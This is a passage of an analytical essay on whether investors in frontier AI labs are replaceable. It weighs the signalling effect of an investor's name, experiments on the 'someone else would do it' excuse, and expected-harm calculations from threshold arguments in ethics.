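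Data-centre companies would make a better test because there are many of them and they rely on different banks. If some of those banks adopted policies against AI lending, a researcher could score each company's exposure as Green and Vallee did and see whether the more exposed companies borrowed and built less.

A pension fund that holds a lab through an index has only the older share campaigns to go by. The South African evidence suggests that if the fund sells quietly, others will buy the shares and the price will hardly move. A public announcement might do more, but the price falls after Ireland's vote seem to have come from what investors expected governments to do next. To have a similar effect, a pension fund's announcement would probably have to persuade lawmakers to act.

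## Counting the effects of an investor's name

A public sale of shares can stigmatise a company, and a public purchase can improve its reputation. People who deal with a young company often can't judge it for themselves, so they look at who has backed it. If the early backer had turned his lab down, a venture capital firm might have supplied the same $10 million, but not his name. So even if r is 1, the lab might not have done the same things without him.

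The most general effect of an investor's name is certification. Outsiders take a respected investor's stake as evidence that the company is sound. A supplier may then give the company credit, or a customer may sign a contract. Crowding-in happens when one investor's participation causes others to invest, join or cooperate. Recruitment is the crowding-in of staff. A name can also give a lab political legitimacy, if regulators and the public treat it as more responsible because of who owns it.

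An investor's name may not have all of these effects. A hedge fund with an excellent record may convince people that a lab will make money without convincing them that it is careful, and a charity may do the opposite.

### What founders give up for a respected investor

*What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (Hsu, 2004) estimated the price of an investor's reputation. Hsu surveyed about 300 young technology companies that had applied to work with students at MIT, and nearly half replied. Of these, 51 had received more than one offer for their first professional funding round, for a total of 148 offers. Hsu could therefore compare offers to the same company, which deals with the problem that the best investors tend to find the best companies.

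Founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a venture capitalist with a high reputation, and those investors paid 10% to 14% less for their shares. The average offer valued the company at $20.6 million before the investment, so that discount comes to between $2 million and $3 million. Only 43% of the companies took the offer with the highest valuation. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* describes one company that accepted a valuation of $12.5 million from a fund with 33 earlier deals in the company's line of business, although a fund with nine such deals had made the highest offer.

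These founders were probably paying for more than a name. Hsu's main measure of reputation was the number of deals an investor had done in the company's industry, and investors who have done many deals can also offer better advice and more contacts. The sample was small, mostly from Massachusetts, and mostly from the internet boom of the late 1990s, when investors were competing hard for start-ups. Still, founders who turn down millions of dollars in valuation clearly care who invests.

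Anthropic's founders may have made the same choice in their first round, if Tallinn is right that they could have got a better price elsewhere. They may have wanted the names of their early backers as well as a limit on the influence of venture capital. His claim about the price therefore supports the view that others would have supplied all the money, but it counts against the view that they would have fully replaced the investor.

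Why should anyone believe an investor's endorsement? Hsu takes three conditions from a 1986 paper by Booth and Smith:

- The investor has a reputation that a bad endorsement would damage.
- That reputation is worth more than the most he could gain from one false endorsement.
- The company pays something for the use of his reputation.

A backer known for worrying about AI may well have a reputation to lose, but the possible gain from a successful lab is now enormous. Suppose he invested $10 million in Anthropic at its first valuation of about $461 million, and later share issues diluted his stake by 90%. At a market value of $1.1 trillion, his stake would still be worth roughly $2 billion. Nobody could have counted on that in 2021, but an investor who endorses a lab today knows that such gains are possible, and anyone who relies on his endorsement should know it too.

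### Whether a name brings workers and other investors

The best evidence on recruitment comes from AngelList, a website where start-ups advertise jobs. From February to April 2020, it put badges such as "Same Investor as Facebook" on the listings of companies with a leading venture capital investor. Each user had a 50% chance of seeing these badges. *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* (Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) analysed 15,221 searches by 8,187 users, which brought up 17,069 start-ups. It compared how users responded to the same start-up with and without its badge, so differences in quality between companies can't explain the results.

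The badge made users 30% more likely to click on a listing and 67% more likely to submit an application. The effect was stronger for early-stage companies, and strong candidates responded as much as weak ones. AngelList also tested a badge showing that a company had raised money in the past six months, but it had no significant effect. Job seekers seem to have cared who had invested and hardly at all whether the company had just raised money, which counts against an investor's claim that only the money mattered.

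How much a lab gains from extra applications depends on how many people it needs. Suppose a lab with 15 vacancies gets 100 applications, a tenth of them from people good enough to hire. It fills 10 posts. If a respected investor raises applications by 67%, the lab gets about 17 good candidates and can fill all 15 posts. A lab with five vacancies would have filled them without the investor, though with fewer good candidates to choose from.

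AngelList could not see whom the companies hired, so the experiment measures interest in jobs rather than growth in staff. AngelList's users also knew little about most of the companies they viewed. Many of the researchers a new AI lab wants will know the founders personally, so they may learn nothing new from a list of investors. But there are few such researchers, so losing even one or two could matter to a small lab.

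The evidence on crowding-in is more mixed. In 1999 Toby Stuart, Ha Hoang and Ralph Hybels found that biotechnology companies with prominent partners and investors went public sooner than others, and at higher valuations. They attributed much of the benefit to the partners' status. But prominent investors may be good at spotting companies that would have gone public early anyway, and statistical controls remove only the differences that researchers can measure. Hsu adds that such results overstate the benefit to founders if they leave out what the founders gave up to get the investor.

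A randomised experiment points the other way. In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) varied what investors learned about start-ups that were raising money. The experiment covered 4,500 active investors and nearly 17,000 emails. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founding team but not to information about existing lead investors. Some names may still attract money, particularly when the investor makes the introductions himself. But neither an early backer nor his critics should assume that others invested because they saw his name on the list.

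Crowding-in also adds less to the lab's budget than the followers invest, because others can replace their money too. Suppose the early backer's name brought in another $5 million. If he had refused, the round would have lost $15 million rather than $10 million. At a replacement rate of 0.95, the lab would have ended up $750,000 short instead of $500,000. The effect is much bigger if his refusal frightens the remaining investors, because the replacement rate then falls as well.

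### The dispute over Anthropic's first backers

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round. He explained why on LessWrong in 2025, while objecting to philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to govern AI through widely held shares in AI companies. According to *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique*, Dai argued that the proposal would reward lab leaders and early investors for increasing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

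Dai did not want his investment to suggest that another lab was a good idea, or that he thought Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough. He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic had invited several people from the same circles, and he suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. He had also considered that it might want cautious people to oversee it. But as he recalled, the invitees would have invested through a special purpose vehicle whose manager held all the votes and was not known for worrying about AI. The company told him that start-ups often use this arrangement, which he thought was true. The arrangement makes oversight an unlikely motive, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted endorsements.

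Another LessWrong user replied that Dai's money was trivial next to the lab's other funding, so he could have invested and said publicly that he was not endorsing the lab. A critic of the early investors disagreed, arguing that they were much harder to replace than later investors and that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people concerned with safety seemed to endorse it. He concluded that a very large part of the company's value rested on this endorsement, and that more investment from such people would have strengthened it further.

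In a separate exchange, Tallinn accepted part of this. He found it plausible, but not certain, that pointing to like-minded investors had helped Anthropic's initial recruiting. But he denied that the company's launch or fundraising had depended on him, and he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

Tallinn's denial concerns money and the critic's main claim concerns staff, so both could be right. But the critic's argument requires that early employees cared about endorsement by people worried about AI, that the investors were part of the reason they thought the lab had it, and that the lab could not have hired equally good people without it.

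The claim that employees cared has some support. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin claims that dozens of people who work on making Anthropic's models more capable would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks they are wrong to believe that their work helps the world, and he doesn't say how he arrived at the number. Even if the number is accurate, these people may have joined because of the founders, the company's stated mission or friends who already worked there, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the investors.

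A single investor's effect is smaller still. If Tallinn had dropped out, a recruit looking for reassurance would still have seen the name of Dustin Moskovitz, who also funded work on AI safety. A refusal by all the investors known for caring about AI safety would have been much more noticeable. The critic therefore has a stronger case about the group than about any one member, though the first respected name on a list can matter much more than the fourth.

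By refusing, Dai withheld his endorsement, but he seems not to have mentioned the refusal publicly until 2023. Someone considering a job at Anthropic in 2021 could not have learned from it that he had doubts.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

A backer can lend a lab his name without owning a stake in it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million in its early years. Open Philanthropy wrote that it made the grant mainly to get a seat on OpenAI's board and build a relationship with the lab, rather than to add to the lab's budget.

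Holden Karnofsky, who helped found and run Open Philanthropy, later defended the grant in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the board seat had allowed his organisation to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial time. He accepted that OpenAI had contributed to more hype and to faster progress, which leaves less time to prepare for the risks. But he called the claim that the lab had been bad for the world "highly debatable". He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents, and that a company in its place would probably have cared less about the dangers.

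In an online discussion of the grant, one defender thought its main possible harm was that it implicitly endorsed OpenAI. This might have encouraged people from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to work there. He guessed that people with such motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and that the money itself had a tiny effect by comparison. He still thought the grant was probably good on balance, because it also brought influence and safety work. Another participant replied that if the speed-up was anywhere near that large, the grant looked even worse.

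The estimate is a guess, and its author admitted that it was higher than most people's. He said that the grant was not the reason most of these people worked at OpenAI. If the grant accounted for 2% of a one-year speed-up, for example, that would be about a week. It is hard to say whether a week matters, but asking who else would have given OpenAI $30 million doesn't help answer that.

Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board was a benefit that an ordinary investor can't claim, but it lasted only a few years. People who joined OpenAI partly because of Open Philanthropy's endorsement could stay much longer. An investor who hopes his influence will make up for the effects of lending his name should compare how long the two are likely to last.

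### Whether an investor can criticise the lab and keep his access

An investor's disclaimer can only influence people who would otherwise have believed what it denies. An engineer who takes a famous investor's backing as a sign that the lab will succeed has no reason to change her mind when he calls the lab reckless. A researcher who took it as a sign that the lab is careful might well reconsider, but only if she hears the criticism. She may miss it, because companies announce their investors in press releases, while investors may post their doubts in forum threads. Even if she does hear it, she may decide that his $10 million investment is better evidence of his opinion than a paragraph he wrote.

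One writer who questioned Tallinn suggested that he publish his concerns about a company before investing, so that engineers considering jobs there would know what to watch for. The writer also argued that investing can look like an endorsement and make it socially harder to speak out later. Tallinn agreed, and added that the signal his investment would send had made him hesitate at the time.

The critic of the early investors doubts that this would work. He thinks an investor who calls a lab bad for the world will at least be excluded from later rounds, and that labs usually hint that they expect investors to stay silent. He gave no examples, so this is his understanding of how such deals work rather than a documented practice. Tallinn's general warnings about AI evidently did not shut him out of Anthropic's second round, but attacks on the lab itself might have.

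The claim is most plausible when a lab has far more willing investors than it needs, because it then loses almost nothing by dropping a critic. This is a problem for an investor who uses the replaceability defence and also promises to speak up, since the easier he is to replace, the less the lab loses by excluding him. If he keeps quiet to protect his access, the public loses a critic it might have kept if an investor with no concerns had taken his place.

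A stock market listing weakens the threat. Banks can still favour some buyers in an offering, but anyone with a brokerage account can buy Anthropic's shares on the exchange, even if they criticise the company.

A listing doesn't remove the effect of a name, though, and neither does buying from another shareholder. ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech* discusses a joint purchase of Anthropic shares by the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation. The stake was small and came with no particular voting rights, but Andrea Armeni of New York University called the foundations' presence "an important signal" and thought they could help hold the company to its public commitments. He did not show that the purchase had changed anything, and the article argues for more investment of this kind. Still, a lab that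 wants legislators to trust it could mention that the Ford Foundation owns some of its shares. No experiment like AngelList's has tested whether legislators would care.

### A checklist for the four investors

An investor can find out a good deal about the value of his name by asking:

1. Will anyone whose decisions matter to the lab know that I have invested?
2. Would those people find it hard to judge the lab without that information?
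3. Do I have a reputation on the point they care about, and would a bad endorsement damage it?
4. Did the lab accept a lower price, or give up anything else, to have me?
5. Would an equally respected name have been there without me?

An investor's name probably adds something if the answer to the first four questions is yes and the answer to the last is no. The answers for the test investors depend partly on who they are.

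| Investor | Who notices | What the name tells them |
|---|---|---|
| The early backer, if known for concern about AI | Possible recruits and other early investors | That a worried person trusts the founders |
| The early backer, if little known | The founders and their lawyers | Very little |
| The IPO subscriber | Her bank | Nothing |
| The market buyer | Nobody | Nothing |
| The index holder | Its members, and perhaps campaigners | That the lab belongs to the index |

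The IPO subscriber and the market buyer can leave the effects of their names out of the calculation. The pension fund can too, as long as it says only that it follows an index. If it answers members' complaints by praising the lab's safety record, the lab can quote that endorsement to legislators, so the fund should check the record first.

The early backer can't prove he was replaceable just by showing that venture capital firms were ready to invest. If people concerned about AI knew and respected him in 2021, he should ask some of the lab's first employees whether they knew he had invested when they took the job, and whether they would have joined if he hadn't.

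## Checking whether the belief in replacement is self-serving

The early backer has to answer most of these questions himself, and some answers suit him much better than others. If other investors would have replaced nearly all his money, he can have a clear conscience about a stake that may be worth $2 billion, but if they would have replaced only half, he helped pay for something he may consider dangerous.

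The investor can arrive at a convenient estimate honestly, because any replacement rate from 0.5 to 0.95 is plausible in his case and nothing he can observe will ever prove him wrong. He can settle near the top of that range without noticing that he prefers it. His critics may be biased towards a low rate. Someone who gave up a two-hundredfold return on principle, for example, would like to believe that refusing made a difference.

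Economists have run experiments on people who can tell themselves that someone else would do the harm anyway. The results show how this excuse changes behaviour and give some evidence on whether people distort their beliefs to use it.

### Mice, money and groups of eight

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) gave 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Of these, 124 decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Anyone who chose the money received €10, but if even one member of a group chose it, all eight of the group's mice died.

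Among people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group lost all its mice. If deciding in a group made no difference, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in 25, so the result needed repeating.

A group member could save the mice only if the other seven all refused the money. Suppose she would give up €50 to save eight mice but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the others will all refuse. Refusing would cost her €10, and a 10% chance of saving the mice is worth only €5 to her. She therefore takes the money, although she would have refused it if the decision had been hers alone.

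Falk and colleagues then replaced the mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of 121 people deciding alone, 39.7% took €10 for themselves instead. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation, 58.3% of 120 people did. When the group members chose a second time, the figure rose by another 12.5 percentage points, but it hardly changed among people deciding alone. Investors who do many deals get similar experience, because they often see a company they turned down raise the money elsewhere.

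In another version, 240 people decided one after another and knew what earlier members of their group had done. Once someone had destroyed the donation, 145 of the 153 people who chose later took the money too. They were much like the market buyer, who knows that the lab has already been paid for its shares. The people who went first were more like the early backer. In the first round, 43.3% of them took the money, about the same share as among people who decided alone. In the second round, after nearly all the groups had lost their donations, 76.7% did.

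Participants behaved more selfishly when they had the excuse, but there is little sign that they deceived themselves to get it. In the simultaneous charity groups, a member's real chance of being pivotal was about 0.22%. Almost everyone guessed higher, and so underestimated how replaceable they were. Falk and colleagues also asked 87 spectators, who had no donation to destroy, to guess the same chance, and paid them €2 if they were accurate. On average, their guesses were about the same as the participants'.

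This comparison could still miss some self-deception. Participants gave their estimates after choosing, and those who took the money tended to think they mattered less. If they lowered their estimates to feel better while the others raised theirs to feel important, the average might not have changed.

### When people agree that the act is wrong

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied whether a social norm, a shared view about how people should behave, makes the excuse less tempting. In a 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, they reported that participants did not use what they call the "replacement excuse" where people shared a norm that the selfish act was immoral. Where there was no norm, participants were more likely to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. Bartling and Özdemir were more cautious in the published version (2023), writing only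 that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse.

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that a norm may not help much. Their participants could earn money by trading, but each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In two of the three markets, each person could make only a limited number of trades, so one person's refusal could reduce the total. In the third, any trader could supply the whole market, so one person's refusal would not save a donation. In that market, 83% of participants attempted trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm, against 16% and 32% in the other two.

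Participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so they had not changed their minds about right and wrong. When Ziegler and colleagues filled a market with people whose moral preferences were all close to the median, it went just as badly, which means a few unscrupulous traders were not responsible for the result. The researchers also told some participants about earlier sessions, and those led to expect more competition traded more.

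Investors in frontier labs have no settled norm to restrain them, because people disagree about whether funding a lab is wrong. If Bartling and Özdemir are right, the excuse is most tempting in cases like this. If Ziegler and colleagues are right, investors might use it even if everyone agreed that funding a lab was wrong.

A newer experiment comes closer to showing that the excuse also affects beliefs. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, surveyed 2,414 people chosen to represent the German population. In one question, participants chose between a flight from Munich to Paris for €85 and a train for €110, with much lower emissions. The tickets were imaginary, but some participants received the price difference in cash if they chose the flight, or triggered a payment to a climate charity if they chose the train.

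Some participants read that someone else might take the flight if they didn't, while others read that their seat might stay empty and go to waste. The two statements imply opposite things about what other people will do, yet both made participants more likely to choose the polluting options, and the one about waste had the larger effect. Both also made participants think that selfish choices were more common. Oddly, this was true even of the statement that the seat might stay empty. Perhaps those who had chosen the flight wanted to think that others would too, although some may have taken the statement as a hint about what was normal.

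Danzer and Holzmann called these results preliminary, but Holzmann reports the same pattern in a later version of the study, in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (2026).

### Whether investors care about their own effect

The replaceability defence assumes that an investor should care about what his own money changes. There is some evidence that even investors with social aims don't usually think this way. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) measured how much more people would pay for a sustainable investment than for a financially equivalent one with no impact. Investors paid a substantial premium, but not significantly more when the investment did more good. The same was true of dedicated impact investors. People responded to differences in impact when they compared several sustainable investments side by side.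 They also felt good about choosing a sustainable investment, regardless of its impact.

Bonnefon, Landier, Sastry and Thesmar studied whether investors value a company's social effects even when their own choice changes nothing. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder cite this work in the literature review of *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* (2025) as support for the view that green investors have deontological motives, meaning that they want to own a company that does good whether or not their purchase helps it do more.

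An investor who would pay extra for shares in a clean company, even though his purchase changes nothing, already thinks that what he owns matters morally. So he can't consistently defend owning shares in a dangerous one solely on the ground that his purchase changes nothing.

Heeb, Kölbel and Weder also consider the possibility that investors do care about their effect but misjudge it. They asked 2,101 German retail investors and 182 academic experts about putting €10,000 into a typical green fund for ten years. The median investor thought this would offset 10% of an average person's carbon emissions, or about eight tonnes. The median expert said 2%, and the most common answer among experts was zero. The experts disagreed a good deal, so 2% is a benchmark rather than a known fact.

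Many of the retail investors assumed from what the companies did that buying the fund supported them directly. People who invest in a company they admire therefore seem inclined to overestimate their effect, while someone defending a stake in a company he distrusts has a reason to underestimate his. The early backer can guard against both mistakes by using the same r for the good his lab does as for the harm.

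### What the experiments can't settle

An excuse can be both convenient and true. In the Bonn experiments, group members who thought they were unlikely to save the mice were right, and most of them still overestimated their chance. Similarly, Holzmann studied a market where participants' purchases caused carbon emissions and found that adding a second buyer increased total emissions. This was apparently because one buyer really did buy what the other left, not because people expected to be replaced. The early backer's wish for r to be high is a reason to check his estimate, but it isn't evidence that r is low.

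An investor may be right that someone else would have funded the lab and still not be excused. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for hiding losses as Enron's finance chief. He thought that if he had refused, the company "would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He was rejecting the defence's moral premise that being replaceable excuses the act, which no experiment on beliefs can test.

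The laboratory also differs from an investment committee in ways that could strengthen or weaken the result. A student who takes €10 gives up the mice in a few minutes and never has to explain why. A committee may spend weeks on a deal, keep minutes and answer to the people whose money it invests. But it may stand to make billions, and nobody pays its members for estimating r accurately. Each member can also use the excuse inside the committee, reasoning that the others would have approved the deal without his vote.

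### Checks to run before and after a deal

An investor should write down his estimate before he commits any money, because afterwards he will have a decision to defend. The note only needs to cover a few points:

- the lowest and highest values of r that he finds plausible
- who he thinks would take his place, how soon and on what terms
- the value of r below which he would not invest

The last is the most revealing, because if he would invest at 0.5 as readily as at 0.95, replaceability is not why he is investing, and he should defend the investment on other grounds. A committee should also put one person's name on the estimate. Falk and colleagues recommend giving individuals clear responsibility, since people behaved worse when they could share it. It is too late for the early backer to write a note for 2021, but he can look for emails from that time. If he never mentioned other investors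 until people criticised him, he probably came up with the argument later.

He can also ask the founders whom they turned away. Suppose the founders refused $6 million from investors who offered the same price, were still willing to invest and would have been acceptable as a second choice. Those investors could have replaced 60% of his $10 million, so r was at least 0.6. To claim 0.95, he would need a reason to think that another $3.5 million would have come from investors who had not yet made an offer.

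The founders may flatter the investor by saying that they needed him, or protect the lab's reputation by saying that everyone wanted to invest. He should therefore check their account by asking some of the people they refused why they were turned away. Someone the founders would never have accepted could not have replaced him, however much money she had.

Someone without a stake in the answer should make a separate estimate. She should see the same facts as the investor but not his estimate, and should earn the same fee whatever she concludes. A bank paid to complete the deal is a poor choice, and so is a campaigner trying to stop it. If the early backer says 0.95 and three outsiders say 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, their middle estimate implies that the lab would have been $3 million short without him, six times the shortfall implied by his own estimate.

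Investors seem to listen to outsiders, up to a point. When Heeb, Kölbel and Weder showed retail investors what the experts thought, the average fee they would pay for the green fund fell from 0.61% to 0.47%. On average, they went from agreeing that the fund made a relevant difference to being more doubtful, but 56% still preferred it to the ordinary fund, compared with 62% of those who hadn't seen the experts' answers. An outside estimate is therefore more likely to influence a decision if the investor has already written down the value of r at which he would walk away.

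A venture capital firm can also use the deals it declined as evidence. If it turned down 20 AI companies and 16 raised the full amount within six months, it has some basis for thinking that investors are usually replaceable. It should count from its files rather than memory, because partners are more likely to remember the famous company they missed than the one that never found the money. The count could understate r for a company the firm wanted to fund, since other investors may have wanted it too. A company that raised the full amount may have had to accept worse terms, so the firm should record the price as well as the total.

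These checks are most useful to the early backer, whose estimate of r depends on private conversations and judgement. The IPO subscriber is less able to deceive herself about r, because her critics can see the same evidence she has in press reports of rationed orders.

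## Calculating the expected difference an investment makes

Suppose the IPO subscriber has run these checks and estimates that r is 0.95, which means her $1 million gave the lab $50,000 more than it would otherwise have had. She may think that $50,000 can't matter to a company with over $100 billion in the bank. A critic who believes that AI could kill everyone may reply that even a tiny chance of contributing to that outweighs any profit. To compare these claims, we need to calculate the expected difference her investment makes, which is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability.

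### Kagan's argument about thresholds

The usual defence of this method comes from *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011), which considers a shopper buying a factory-farmed chicken. Each time the butcher has sold 25 chickens, he orders another crate, and the farm raises and kills 25 more. The shopper therefore has a 24 in 25 chance of changing nothing and a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer. In expectation, she causes one chicken to suffer, the same as if the butcher had ordered a single chicken to replace hers.

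The size of the crate doesn't change the expected harm of each purchase. If one purchase in a thousand triggers a thousand units of harm, each purchase has an expected harm of one unit.

Kagan then explains that whether a customer makes a difference depends on the total sold that day, so it is a mistake to think that only the 25th customer matters. If the butcher sells exactly 50 chickens, any of the 50 customers could have prevented the second order by staying at home. If he sells 67, none of them could have, including the one who bought the 50th. The same goes for investors. Suppose a lab needs $100 million to open, and nobody would replace an investor who dropped out. If it raises exactly $100 million, every investor is pivotal, regardless of who signed first. If it raises $124 million, no investor who put in $10 million is pivotal.

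There is an exception for shoppers who know that their purchase will trigger nothing. For example, a shopper may have reliable information that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, which makes hers the 67th. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to her purchase unless it has some other effect, such as encouraging other people to eat chicken.

This exception doesn't cover the IPO subscriber if her order could have moved the price. Investors had ordered several times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, so her order was not going to decide whether the offering went ahead. But suppose the banks add $1 to the share price for every extra $20 billion of orders (the real banks published no such rule). Her $1 million order then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of raising the price by $1, which would bring Anthropic $956 million on its new shares. The expected gain to the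 lab is about $48,000, close to the figure for an r of 0.95. She has to count that $48,000 even if she is almost certain that her order changed nothing.

### The investor's version, with numbers

For an investor, the calculation is

expected change in harm = money × (1 − r) × effect of one more dollar on the lab's risk × harm

The risk figures here are invented. Suppose that giving a lab $80 billion raises the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage point. That comes to 8 million expected deaths, or one for every $10,000. If the subscriber's $1 million leaves the lab with $50,000 more than it would otherwise have had, she causes 5 expected deaths, compared with 100 if nobody would have replaced her money.

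Five expected deaths doesn't mean that five people will die. It means that she has added one chance in 1.6 billion of everybody dying.

| Replacement rate (r) | Extra money for the lab | Expected deaths from $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | 100 |
| 0.8 | $200,000 | 20 |
| 0.95 | $50,000 | 5 |
| 0.999 | $1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 | nothing | 0 |

The row for 0.8 applies if the critic fears all the labs equally and the money would otherwise have gone outside AI, because 0.8 was the replacement rate for the labs as a group in the earlier example.

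At an r of 0.999, the result is a tenth of a death. Her shares gained about $171,000 on their first day of trading, and few people would accept a one in ten chance of killing a stranger for that much money. The figure falls to a thousandth of a death only at an r of 0.99999, and nobody can estimate a replacement rate that precisely. So if these inputs are anywhere near right, a high r is not enough to clear her.

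The expected harm is zero only if r is exactly 1. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, uses Williams's chemist, George, to show why a critic can't use Kagan's reasoning in that case. On that reasoning, the size of a difference can offset a small chance of making it. But if another equally productive chemist is certain to take George's job, George has no chance of making a difference, so the expected difference is zero.

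Venkatesh doubts that replacement is often so complete. Under a scheme that caps carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits, a household that cuts its emissions by a tonne frees a permit for someone else to use. But some emissions need no permit, so the total probably still falls, though by less than a tonne. Similarly, an investor with an r of 0.95 still adds to a lab's expected funding, but by less than the amount invested.

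If the lab makes the world safer, the same calculation gives an expected benefit. Suppose that the $80 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point, perhaps because the lab finds ways to make everybody's AI systems safer. The subscriber then saves 5 lives in expectation if r is 0.95, and a tenth of a life if r is 0.999. A high r makes the expected harm or benefit smaller, but it cannot turn a harm into a benefit or a benefit into a harm.

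### Budolfson's objection

Kagan assumes that a shopper who doesn't know where the threshold is should treat the expected effect of her purchase as equal to the average effect of all such purchases. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that we usually know too much about where the threshold is to equate the two.

His example is Richard, who sells paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He sells the rest for almost nothing to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. If sales ever passed a threshold of 18,000 in a month, he would print 5,000 more shirts for the next. By Kagan's reasoning, buying one shirt should cause about one more to be printed. But a customer who knows Richard's sales history knows that sales have practically no chance of reaching exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of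 buying a shirt is close to zero.

Budolfson thinks that real markets are full of this sort of slack. Supermarkets throw meat away, and wholesalers sell their leftovers to dog food makers. The slack needn't be large as long as it is reliable. He compares the shopper to a voter who has almost no chance of casting the deciding vote because one candidate has a clear lead. He argues that the most important factor is how far sales are from the nearest tipping point, which Kagan's sum leaves out.

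He also doubts that crossing a threshold would have a large enough effect. Even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change the size of their herds, which depend more on their land, budgets and the cost of feed.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them. Each purchase is then less likely to cross a threshold, but crossing one should have a larger effect. Richard's customer can dismiss her effect only because Budolfson tells us both the threshold and the sales figures. Someone buying a chicken knows neither, and Hedden thinks even industry experts couldn't work out where the thresholds are over the long run. He adds that ranchers who earn less this year will have less to invest next year, and some may leave the business. He thinks consumers are most likely to have large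 effects by influencing such investment decisions.

McMullen and Halteman (2018) argue in *Against Inefficacy Objections* that a shopper's choices do affect production, because farms compete too hard and supply chains run too efficiently to leave much slack. Norcross, in *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*, allows for far more slack than he thinks exists. If each uneaten chicken spares only a twentieth of a chicken, the shopper still has to weigh her dinner against two days of suffering, since a factory-farmed chicken lives for about six weeks. The same discount would cut the subscriber's 5 expected deaths to a quarter of a death, which is still not a trivial harm to cause for money.

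The dispute isn't over. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* describes the attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference as unsuccessful "or at best inconclusive". But Hedden seems right that Budolfson's argument depends on what the buyer knows, and investors often know more than shoppers do.

### Which side fits a funding round

In *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?*, a German paper on whether threshold arguments work when more people act than the outcome requires, Mösenbacher distinguishes periodic thresholds from single ones. The butcher has a periodic threshold because he reorders after every 25 sales, so another threshold is always nearby. The minimum a company must raise before it can open is a single threshold. Once the total is well past that minimum, one more contribution makes no difference to whether the company opens.

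Suppose a backer is considering a $10 million investment in the lab that needs $100 million to open. He is pivotal if the others, including anyone who would replace him, supply between $90 million and $100 million. If he knows only that their total is equally likely to be anything from $80 million to $180 million, the chance of that is 10%. A 10% chance of deciding whether a $100 million lab opens makes an expected difference of $10 million, just as Kagan's argument implies. If the founders then show him signed commitments for $150 million, his chance of being pivotal drops to almost zero, so Budolfson is right in this case.

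Some rounds also have a cap. If a lab will take at most $500 million and investors have offered $700 million, each investor it admits keeps another one out. But caps are often less firm than they look. Anthropic enlarged its offering after seeing the orders, so investors who seemed to be competing for a fixed number of shares probably helped to increase that number. An investor who relies on a cap should find out whether the lab has raised one before.

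Rationing fits Budolfson's argument better. Hedden admits in a footnote that his reply would fail if a seller arranged things so that demand stayed well away from the thresholds. He thinks this unlikely in farming, where many producers act independently. But the banks that run a public offering do something very similar when they choose a price at which they expect more orders than shares. One small investor is therefore very unlikely to decide whether the offering succeeds.

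The price is harder to classify. The banks set it by watching orders, which suggests periodic thresholds a dollar or so apart. But they may pay attention only to large funds and treat a $1 million order as noise. Budolfson gives a similar example: switching off the lights at home lowers the local voltage too slightly for the power company to measure. If the banks ignore small orders, the subscriber's expected $48,000 shrinks towards zero. She can't tell from outside whether they do, so she should put some weight on both possibilities. If she gives a 10% chance to the $20 billion rule and 90% to no effect, her expected contribution is about $4,800, and the expected number of deaths falls to about 0.5.

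An investment is much less likely to displace another investor when a funding round is unfilled. While OpenAI was short of investors in late 2026, for example, another $1 million would probably have gone into the company without displacing anyone.

### What one more dollar does to the risk

The effect of money on risk has so far been an assumption, and it is the weakest part of the calculation. No experiment can compare a world in which a lab receives $80 billion with one in which it doesn't. Forecasts by people such as Amodei don't measure the effect either. A 25% chance that AI goes very badly covers every lab and every government, so it leaves open how much of the risk would remain if one lab had less money.

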